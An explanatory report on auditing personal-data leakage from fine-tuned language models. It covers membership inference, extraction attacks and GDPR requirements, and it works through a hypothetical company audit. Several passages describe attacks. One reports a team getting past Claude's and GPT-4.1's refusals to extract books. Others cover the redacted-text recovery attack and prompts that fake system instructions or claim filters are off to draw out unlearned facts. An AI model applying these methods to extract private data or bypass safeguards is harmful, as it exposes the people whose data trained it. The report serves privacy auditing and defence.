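*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) sorts attackers by what they know. An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the training data. A partially informed attacker knows the text around a missing detail, and an informed one also has a list of candidates for it. In the company's case, these might be a stranger, an acquaintance of Anna's and a former employee.

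| What the auditor has | Former employee | Acquaintance | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of an email | Yes, for any mailbox they kept | Sometimes a forwarded copy, more often a rough memory | Only if emails have leaked |
| Original open model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training settings | Perhaps | Only what the company publishes | Only what the company publishes |
| Similar emails from outside the training data | Perhaps | A few | Another firm's emails, or a public collection |
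| Unusual text planted in the data | Unlikely | Only their own emails to the company | Only their own emails to the company |

The exact text matters most because both kinds of attack depend on it. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) measured how much less an attacker can extract with only the gist in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They gave seven open models 200 tokens of web text that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle. With the original wording, GPT-J-6B produced 726 of 4,695 email addresses correctly. The models recovered about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles when the team reworded the text in English, and about a tenth as many when the team reworded it in another language.

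For models trained on many languages, translating the text faithfully reduced the number of email addresses they produced by less than rewording it did. Llama 3.2 3B produced 329 addresses from the English text and 195 from a French translation. Someone with a translated copy of Anna's email may therefore have a better chance than someone who half-remembers the original. Part of the drop after rewording may come from lost clues, since the rewording changed the order of the names.

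Attackers can more easily find out the technical details they need to train reference models. Published weights reveal the architecture. Attackers can usually also learn which model the developers started from, because popular open-model licences require developers to name it, as Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *R.R.*

An outsider would have a harder time getting similar emails, and without them an attacker can't tell how often the attack is wrong. The company used its 1,000 held-back canaries to check that the false positive rate (FPR) was about 1%. An attacker who sets the threshold using the wrong kind of text could have a far higher rate without knowing it, as happened with scientific papers and forum posts in the OLMo experiment.

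The planted emails raise the score because the company made them unusual and repeated each one eight times, but they don't help anyone attack Anna. In the Google team's audit of synthetic text, the attack was much better at finding strange generated emails than real Enron emails. A customer could send the company strange messages before training and look for traces of them later, but would learn only about those messages.

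### Measures that assume the attacker knows the answer

Some extraction measures give the attacker an advantage that not even an insider would have. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, calculate the highest chance of extracting a text under any sampling settings. At each step, they look up the rank r of the correct token among the model's choices. An attacker who knew r could limit sampling to the r most likely tokens and raise the temperature until all of them were about equally likely. The correct token would then come out with probability 1/r. For a text of l tokens, the chance of extraction in one try is therefore at most

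1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₗ

In an invented example, Anna's phone number has four tokens, ranked 1, 3, 2 and 5. The bound is 1/30. If the model's probabilities for these tokens are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05, ordinary sampling produces the number about once in 1,300 tries. The bound is 44 times as high, but an attacker could reach it only by knowing the rank of each correct token in advance. Liu, Evans and Xiong acknowledge that a realistic attacker could not do this. An attacker who tried every combination of the top five tokens at each step would find the number within 625 guesses, so the practical risk lies between the sampling rate and the bound.

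*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared what an auditor and an outsider could extract, using 16,647 passages from GPT-J-6B's training data. In the auditor's test, the model was given the true start of each passage and completed 5,010 of them. In the outsider's test, the team generated several hundred billion tokens from prompts written without the training data. This recovered 1,799 of those 5,010 passages, just over a third.

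It also recovered 618 passages that the auditor's test had missed, so even a well-informed audit doesn't give an upper limit on how much can be extracted. However, the team used the training data to recognise which outputs were copies, and an outsider would have to identify them some other way.

### Why most accusations can be wrong

A membership attack that does well in an audit can be almost useless for finding training-set members in a large group. Suppose the attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the attacker has 1,000 candidate emails, one of which was in the training data. On average, the attack flags 0.1 members and 9.99 non-members, so only about 1% of the emails it flags were in the training data.

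This share is called precision. If π is the share of candidates that are members,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A flag multiplies the odds that a candidate is a member by TPR/FPR, which is 10 in this example. Odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. In the company's audit, 300 of 310 flags were correct because half of the canaries were members. With the same TPR and FPR but only one member per 1,000 candidates, about 3% of flags would be correct.

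The same calculation works for published attacks. Ilić and colleagues report that their EZ attack on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on news texts, detected 46.7% of members at an FPR of 1% and 14.0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Brave, the browser company behind the context-aware attack, reports a TPR of 32% at an FPR of 1% for Pythia 2.8B on scientific papers in its summary, *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*.

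| Attack | TPR | FPR | Precision, 1 member in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| Context-aware attack | 32% | 1% | 3% | 24% | 78% | 97% |
| EZ, news texts | 46.7% | 1% | 4% | 32% | 84% | 98% |
| EZ, lower FPR | 14.0% | 0.1% | 12% | 59% | 94% | 99% |

When members are rare, a low false positive rate helps the attacker more than a high true positive rate. The last attack identifies less than a third as many members as the one above it, but the records it labels as members are nearly three times as likely to be members. However rare members are, an attacker can still identify a customer whose email scores higher than any non-member's.

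It also gives little protection when the attacker has only a few candidates. Suppose Anna's landlord has a copy of a complaint and already thinks there is an even chance she sent it to the company. If the attack in the first row flags the complaint, he can be 91% sure she did.

Membership in the training data may also be sensitive in itself. Researchers first developed membership inference for genetic data, as Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, and being in a medical study can reveal that a person has the disease. Suppose a clinic treats 2,000 of the 10,000 adults in a town and fine-tunes a model on its patients' messages. An attacker has a note in which Anna describes her symptoms, and he wants to know whether she sent it to the clinic. Before the attack, he might put the chance at 20%. A flag from the first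 attack would raise it to 71%. He would then think that she was probably a patient, and she may suffer from the accusation even if it is wrong.

### What attackers recovered from redacted text

Meng and colleagues tested a partially informed attacker, who has the training texts with personal details blanked out. Anyone can get these texts if a developer publishes redacted data alongside a model. The attacker can also query the fine-tuned model for token probabilities and knows which open model it was fine-tuned from.

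The researchers fine-tuned four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, for three passes over each of three datasets. Their "Recollection and Ranking" attack first has the fine-tuned model suggest what belongs in each blank, using the text on both sides. It repeats this 40 times, then ranks the suggestions and uses only the top one as its answer. In most cases, it ranks them by comparing their loss under the fine-tuned and original models.

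| Dataset | Correct top suggestion, lowest of four models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights court judgments | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| Enron emails | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Synthetic texts from a privacy competition | 22.1% | 28.9% |

On average, this was about twice the accuracy of earlier attacks. Accuracy usually rose with more context. With Llama 3.1 8B and the court judgments, it rose from 23% for texts of 50 to 100 words to 35% for texts of 150 to 200 words.

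Meng and colleagues did not run the attack on comparable texts that the models had not seen, so these figures are not leakage rates. The attack recovered places more often than people's names, and anyone might guess "New York" in an American business email. The researchers also fine-tuned on only 4,000 of Enron's 500,000 emails and tested no defences. The results do show that blanking out names doesn't reliably hide them from someone who can query a model trained on the originals.

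### What researchers extracted from chat products

In 2023, ChatGPT at first seemed to leak much less training text than other models. Nasr and colleagues generated 50 million tokens from it with an ordinary extraction attack, and only 0.02% were in copied passages of at least 50 tokens. The rate was about 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that was not tuned for conversation. A new attack then raised ChatGPT's rate about 150-fold. With $200 of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, including personal details of dozens of people.

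In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four later products in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books by giving the model a short opening from each and asking for more. They counted only long, nearly exact passages in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book, from one run per product.

| Product | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main extraction stage |
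|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the team had to get around their safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied without a workaround. The table doesn't rank the products by safety, because the team used different settings for each.

Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, the team tried a novel published after the models were trained, and the attack failed on all four products, as expected. The team mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized heavily, and famous novels appear in many copies and quotations. An email that Anna sent once is much harder to extract. The experiment shows that a product's safeguards can fail, but it provides little evidence of how often such failures would expose a private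 person.

### What a chat product hides

Developers train chat models to answer as an assistant and to refuse certain requests. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of AI companies' privacy policies, reports that Anthropic trains its models to "not disclose or repeat personal data" learned in training, even when a user asks for it. Such training makes disclosure less likely but doesn't necessarily remove the data from the model.

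*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta published, one from before chat training and one from after. The earlier version reproduced large parts of copyrighted books, while the chat version reproduced almost nothing. After the team trained the chat version further on a different author's novels, it reproduced most of the memorized text again. The text must still have been in the weights, since the new training data did not contain it.

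In the same study, output filters lowered some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A filter can block an exact copy of a known phone number, but the operator needs a list of what to block, and the same number in a different format may get through.

Restrictions on access make an attack slower and less precise. Liu, Evans and Xiong report that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 gives no token probabilities, while the interfaces for GPT-4 and Gemini give up to 20 per step. Without probabilities, an attacker can't directly compute the loss that most membership attacks need. Query limits slow attackers most when text is hard to extract. If a model produces Anna's number once in 1,000 tries, an attacker needs about 2,300 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it. With a limit of 100 queries a day, this takes about 23 days on one account.

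Published weights have none of these protections, and anyone who downloads them can also train the model further. If the company audited its model only through a chat window, the score could greatly understate the leakage possible from published weights, even if it was realistic for a hosted service.

### The dispute over which attacker to measure

Liu, Evans and Xiong argue for measuring the worst case, because one extraction can do irreversible harm however well the model behaves on average. ChatGPT appeared safe in 2023, for example, but its low score lasted only until someone found a better attack. Membership attacks have also improved. The EZ attack detected 14.0% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% in earlier work. A company that publishes weights has to expect better attacks for as long as copies exist, and it can't know who has kept Anna's emails. Mitchell and colleagues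 add that even low leakage in a strong audit is often not enough to call a model private, and they recommend formal protection such as differential privacy (DP) as well.

Those who prefer realistic attackers object that worst-case figures can lead developers to add unnecessary protection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that the attacker in the standard DP analysis, who sees every training step, is often unrealistic. It recommends using audits to estimate leakage in real settings, but accepts that some situations may require assuming the stronger attacker. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) considers an attacker who can only query a hosted model, and argues that the standard privacy methods are poorly suited to this case.

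Unneeded protection makes a model worse, and VaultGemma's weak score on factual questions suggests that the loss can be large. If the company added noise until nobody could detect even a strange email repeated eight times, it might make every customer's replies worse to stop an attack that requires a copy of the email. It might also spend effort protecting emails that don't need it. Liu, Evans and Xiong found that form emails and standard notices were among the easiest texts to extract, and many of these reveal nothing about anyone.

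Testing against realistic attackers makes the most sense for a hosted service, because its operator can respond when attacks improve. A company that publishes its model's weights has good reason to assume that attackers have full access and use the best available attack. They may still know little about Anna, since a better algorithm doesn't give a stranger her old emails, although a data breach might. The company could therefore assume full access and the best attack in every test, and report separate results for attackers who have the full email, a reworded version or only her name.

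More experiments that vary only the attacker's knowledge would narrow the disagreement. Nazare and colleagues did this for the wording of the prompt, but their ratios don't directly apply to a model fine-tuned on customer emails. The company could run such an experiment on its planted emails and use the held-back ones to measure how often each attacker succeeds by guessing. It could also give outside teams the weights and a fixed budget, and ask them to recover planted order numbers without seeing the training data. The worst-case score would be a fair guide to the risk if skilled teams recovered nearly as many as the auditor. If they recovered almost none, there would be less reason to accept a loss of quality, at least until attacks improved.

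Testing old models against new attacks every year would show how quickly audit results go out of date. Developers would also need to measure how much each level of protection reduces quality on the task itself, for example by counting how many drafted replies staff have to correct.

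## From audit results to a release decision

After testing, the developer has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the model, and how many of them to publish. Google's technical reports show how one large developer has handled publication.

### What Google has published about its models

Google has measured memorization in several generations of its models. *Gemma* (2024), the report on its first family of open models, found that they had memorized some potentially personal data. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual extraction test and counts a copy as approximate if it differs from the original by up to 10%. Approximate copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones in Gemma 3. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a ratio of only 1.5 for the first Gemma models and 14 for Gemini 1.5, so counting only exact copies now misses most of the copying.

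The Gemma 3 models memorized less than earlier ones. The rates appear only in a chart with a logarithmic scale, so readers can rank the models but can't read off exact percentages.

An automatic detector found no personal information in the text that the Gemma 3 models had memorized. The detector uses broad rules and raises many false alarms, which makes a result of zero more convincing. But the Gemma 3 report doesn't say how many memorized outputs the detector checked. If it checked 500, for example, up to 0.6% of such outputs could still contain personal information, at 95% confidence.

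*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which Google published in July 2026 with a new family of open models, has no memorization figures in its main text. Google filtered the training data to remove certain personal information and reduce the risk of "recitation", but the main text describes no test of whether the filtering worked. Google may have run one without publishing it. The gap matters because anyone can download these models. Google wrote in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* that "the irreversible nature of weight releases requires rigorous risk assessment".

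| Report | Form of release | Memorization | Personal information in memorized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma*, 2024 | Weights | Measured | Some |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, March 2025 | Weights | Lower than in earlier models | None found |
| *Gemini 2.5*, July 2025 | Online service | Measured on over 700,000 documents | None found |
| *VaultGemma*, 2025 | Weights | None detected in about a million passages | None, as there was no memorized text |
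| *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, July 2026 | Weights | No figures in the main text | No figures in the main text |

Google also publishes a summary of Gemma 4's training data. AIAL, a research lab that grades such summaries, gave it a C. Even a perfect summary would show only where the data came from, not how much of it an attacker could extract.

### What European regulators ask for

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a reason to claim that a finished model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) explained how national regulators should judge such claims. Regulators have to decide case by case, because a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Its parameters may retain the data even if nobody can read it there directly.

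A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data trained it: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that the model would output the data in response to queries, whether or not the user wanted it. An average extraction rate can't establish this, because one customer with an extractable phone number is enough to disqualify the model.

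According to the opinion, regulators should also assume that an attacker will use "all the means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost and time of an attack, the available technology and any extra information the attacker might have. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people can attack a public model with unknown methods. Output filters may reduce leakage through queries, but they don't protect against someone who has the model itself.

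The EDPB lists several kinds of attack that developers could test, including membership inference and regurgitation, but says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Developers also need to document the attackers they assumed, their protective measures and their results. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rules.

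The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 also leave the design of the tests open. The NIST guidelines by Near and colleagues give loose ranges for ε, but these apply only to models trained with differential privacy (DP).

In the hypothetical example, the company's first audit would make a claim of anonymity hard to defend. If real customers were as easy to detect as the planted canaries, someone who had a copy of Anna's complaint and thought it 50% likely that she had sent it to the company could become 97% sure that she had. A regulator would have to judge how likely it is that anyone has such a copy.

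Even a much better audit could not show that the whole model is anonymous. The condition covers everyone whose data trained the model, which on a plain reading includes people in the pretraining data, and the company has never seen that data. Its tests can only support a claim about what fine-tuning added. The company may still be able to publish the model, but it has to treat the release as a use of personal data and comply with the GDPR.

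### Setting limits before seeing the results

Without an official threshold, a developer could look at its results and then choose a limit that they meet. In *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases* (2026), James Dreben proposes a safeguard borrowed from clinical trials, where researchers publish their plan before they collect results.

Under this proposal, a developer that releases a model trained with DP signs a public record. The record states the exact guarantee, the settings an expert would need to check it, and the tests the developer chose before seeing any results. For each test, it gives the assumed attacker, the sampling method, the number of queries and the decision threshold. An outside auditor who runs one of these tests publishes a second record, which lists any departures from the plan and classifies the result as a lower bound on ε, evidence of leakage, inconclusive,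 or not applicable. Dreben does not want the software that displays these records to label a model "passed", because a signed plan doesn't make the developer's claims true.

VaultGemma prompted the proposal for pre-registration. Google and Diwan et al. got different results for the model mainly because they tested different passages. If Google had published its test plan in advance, readers would have known whether its claim was meant to cover heavily repeated text. But pre-registration would not have required Google to choose a harder test, since developers can pre-register weak ones.

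The company has no DP guarantee to record for its first model, but it can fix its tests. Before training, it writes down three limits (all invented):

- **Extraction:** an attacker must not be able to extract any real customer's phone number, postal address or email address within 100,000 tries, at 90% confidence. The company will list separately any details that the original open model also completes.
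- **Membership inference:** at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack may flag no more than 30 of the 1,000 planted canaries.
- **Quality:** staff may have to correct no more than 30% of the replies that the model drafts.

The company based the second limit on the harm it was willing to accept. If the attack could detect 5% of customers at a false positive rate of 1%, someone who started at even odds could become 83% sure that a person was a customer, which the company decided was too much. It set the limit at 30 canaries instead of 50 to allow for chance. If the canaries behave independently, a model with a true detection rate of 5% would pass only about once in 800 audits. A clinic would have reason to choose a stricter limit.

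If someone publishes a better attack before the release, the company should also run it and label it as unplanned, rather than use the original plan to justify an outdated audit.

A dated plan could also matter in court. Cooper and colleagues note that scientific papers on extraction now often appear in litigation, and that people who cite them don't always check whether the evidence came from a valid procedure. A company that recorded its sample, threshold and comparison text in advance can show what its figures mean.

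### Choosing what to release

The first model exceeds both privacy limits. The attack flagged 300 planted canaries, and the extraction test found contact details for 64 customers (an invented figure).

The company could offer the model as a service instead of publishing the weights. It could still publish them later, but it could not take them back once they were public. That is a good reason to start with a service when results are close to the limit. These results are not close, and anyone who stole the weights would still have a model containing the 64 customers' details.

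Synthetic emails might be enough for partners who only want examples to train their own models. Mitchell and colleagues found that much less leaked from synthetic text than from the model that wrote it, but the company would have to audit the text separately. Dreben points out that the claims about a private generator, its synthetic dataset and a model trained on that dataset form a chain, and that each stage probably needs its own record. The company's first model has no DP guarantee, so its synthetic text would not inherit one.

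The firms that want this model need to run it on their own computers, so the company decides to train it again.

### Cleaning the data and adding differential privacy

Removing duplicates takes little effort and reduces the repetition that makes text easy to memorize. In the company's emails, stripping out quoted text and signatures removes much of this repetition, but it doesn't protect a complaint that Anna wrote only once.

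Filtering replaces details such as phone numbers before training, so the company's model could learn only the details that the filter missed. The models that Meng and colleagues attacked, by contrast, had trained on the original text.

A filter's misses add up for frequent customers. Suppose the filter catches 98% of phone numbers and Anna's number appears in 20 emails. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one copy remained would be 33%. In practice, a filter that can't recognise the way Anna writes her number may miss all 20.

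DP is the only one of these fixes that limits attacks nobody has invented yet. To meet its membership limit by proof alone, the company would need an ε of at most ln 5, or about 1.6, for a whole customer. This keeps the true positive rate at or below 5% when the false positive rate is 1%.

Training at that level might make the replies much worse. At ε = 4, the guarantee allows a true positive rate of up to 55%, so it alone would not ensure that the model meets the limit. But actual leakage is often much lower, so the company can train at ε = 4 and run the membership test to check whether the model meets the stricter limit against known attacks. The guarantee would still provide some protection against unknown attacks.

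### Why unlearning is a weak substitute for retraining

If Anna asks the company to delete her data, it can remove her emails and retrain the model, but this takes a full training run. Unlearning methods instead adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, tested whether the information could still be recovered after unlearning.

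Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then tried six methods of making it forget some of those authors. Two of the methods left the weights unchanged and only added material to the model's input. These two did badly, especially when the number of authors to forget rose from two to 20. Anyone who downloads the weights can also leave out the added material.

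The other four methods change the model. NPO and SimNPO train it away from the unwanted answers, and AltPO also trains it towards plausible alternatives. RMU redirects the model's internal representations of the unwanted facts.

On plain questions, most of these methods seemed to work. The standard score, forget quality, measures how closely a model's behaviour matches that of a model that never trained on the facts. The best score is 1. Gupta and colleagues then used 40 questions to attack the models that had to forget two authors. A second language model wrote prompts to draw out the answers and revised those that failed. Some prompts included a claim of academic purpose or a pretence that safety filters were off. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed.

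| Method | Forget quality | Attacks judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | Not given | 87.5% |

The type of prompt made a large difference. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions succeeded at least 82.5% of the time with every method, while multiple-choice prompts succeeded between 45% and 70% of the time. Translating the plain questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of replies, though by a different measure. A company that tested its model only with plain or translated questions could have wrongly concluded that the facts were gone.

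The success rates in the table probably overstate how much information the models retained. Gupta and colleagues give no success rate for a model that was never trained on the facts, so lucky guesses count as leaks. In their main example, the SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could guess from his name. The judge also counted a reply as a leak although the model had invented the occupations of the author's parents, and a human reviewer agreed with the judge on only seven of ten replies.

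However, guessing can't explain everything, because one model repeated word for word a long sentence from its training data about how an author's parents had influenced his style. A high forget-quality score is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone, although the study doesn't establish how much remained.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that a model can often infer a forgotten fact from related ones. If the company removed Anna's address from its model but left the fact that she lived above the only bakery in a particular village, an attacker could still find her. The researchers made the forgetting more thorough by also removing the supporting facts.

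Tests can also overstate leakage. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that many evaluations add information to the model, which makes it hard to tell what the model already contained.

The attacks in the Microsoft study used only prompts. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further, as Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues did to recover memorized novels. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that no standard benchmark covers attackers who have the weights and adapt their attacks to the unlearning procedure.

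The company could run a fairer test with its canaries by applying an unlearning method to 500 of the 1,000 planted emails and comparing those 500 with the held-back ones. If the method worked perfectly, no attacker could tell the two groups apart. Unusually poor predictions on the deleted emails would also be a warning, because an attacker could use them to recognise which emails had been deleted.

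Without strong results from such a test, the company should not rely on unlearning for weights it plans to publish. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary measure in a hosted service, where the company can respond to new attacks and remove the data properly at the next training run.

| Fix | Where it helps most | What remains | New training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Signatures and quoted replies | Text that occurs once | Yes |
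| Filtering | Details in a recognisable format | Details that the filter misses, and the rest of the email | Yes |
| DP fine-tuning | All the fine-tuning data, against any attack | Leakage within the guarantee, and anything from pretraining | Yes |
| Unlearning | Individual requests for deletion | Possibly the information itself | No |

### Testing again after a fix

The company has to repeat all its tests on the new model, including the quality test. It should search the output for a list of contact details taken from the original emails, because a list taken from the filtered emails could miss details that survived in a form the filter didn't recognise.

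Each training run also needs new canaries and new coin flips. Otherwise, engineers who have seen the earlier results might choose settings that happen to suit the old canaries. As before, the company should insert the new canaries after cleaning the data. It can test the filter with a separate set of fake contact details and count how many get past.

Testing one version after another until one passes makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. With the limit of 30 canaries, a model with a true detection rate of 5% has about a 0.6% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. With a limit of 36, the chance would be about 2% for one attempt and 10% for five. The company therefore keeps the limit of 30, tests at most five versions and reports every version it tests.

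### The company's audit report

For its second model, the company removes quoted replies and signatures, replaces contact details with placeholders, and fine-tunes with customer-level differential privacy. It also gives an outside team the weights, but not the training data, for ten days and asks them to recover planted order numbers.

Both models reveal three customers' contact details, but so does the original open model, which anyone can already download. The company tells those customers and blocks the details in its own service, although it can't block them in the published weights. It doesn't claim that the model is anonymous.

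The final report fits on one page. All its figures are invented.

| Item | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 500,000 emails from 60,000 customers | The same emails after cleaning |
| DP guarantee | None | ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁸ for adding or removing one customer |
| Assumed attacker | Has the weights, the original open model and the full text of an email | The same |
| Customers with extractable contact details (limit: 0) | 64 | 0 |
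| Customers whose details the original model also completes | 3 | 3 |
| Canaries flagged (limit: 30 planted) | 300 of 1,000 planted, 10 of 1,000 held back | 22 of 1,000 planted, 10 of 1,000 held back |
| Lower bound on ε at 95% confidence, for replacing one customer | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Planted order numbers with a probability of at least one in a million | 180 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Planted order numbers that the outside team recovered | Not tested | 0 |
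| Drafted replies that staff had to correct (limit: 30%) | 22% | 27% |
| Departures from the plan | None | The outside team's test was an addition |
| Not tested | Other pretraining data, guesses about personal traits, leaks from connected databases | The same |
| Decision | Do not release; delete the weights | Publish the weights |
| After release | Not applicable | Run new attacks every year, publish the results and warn users if one succeeds |
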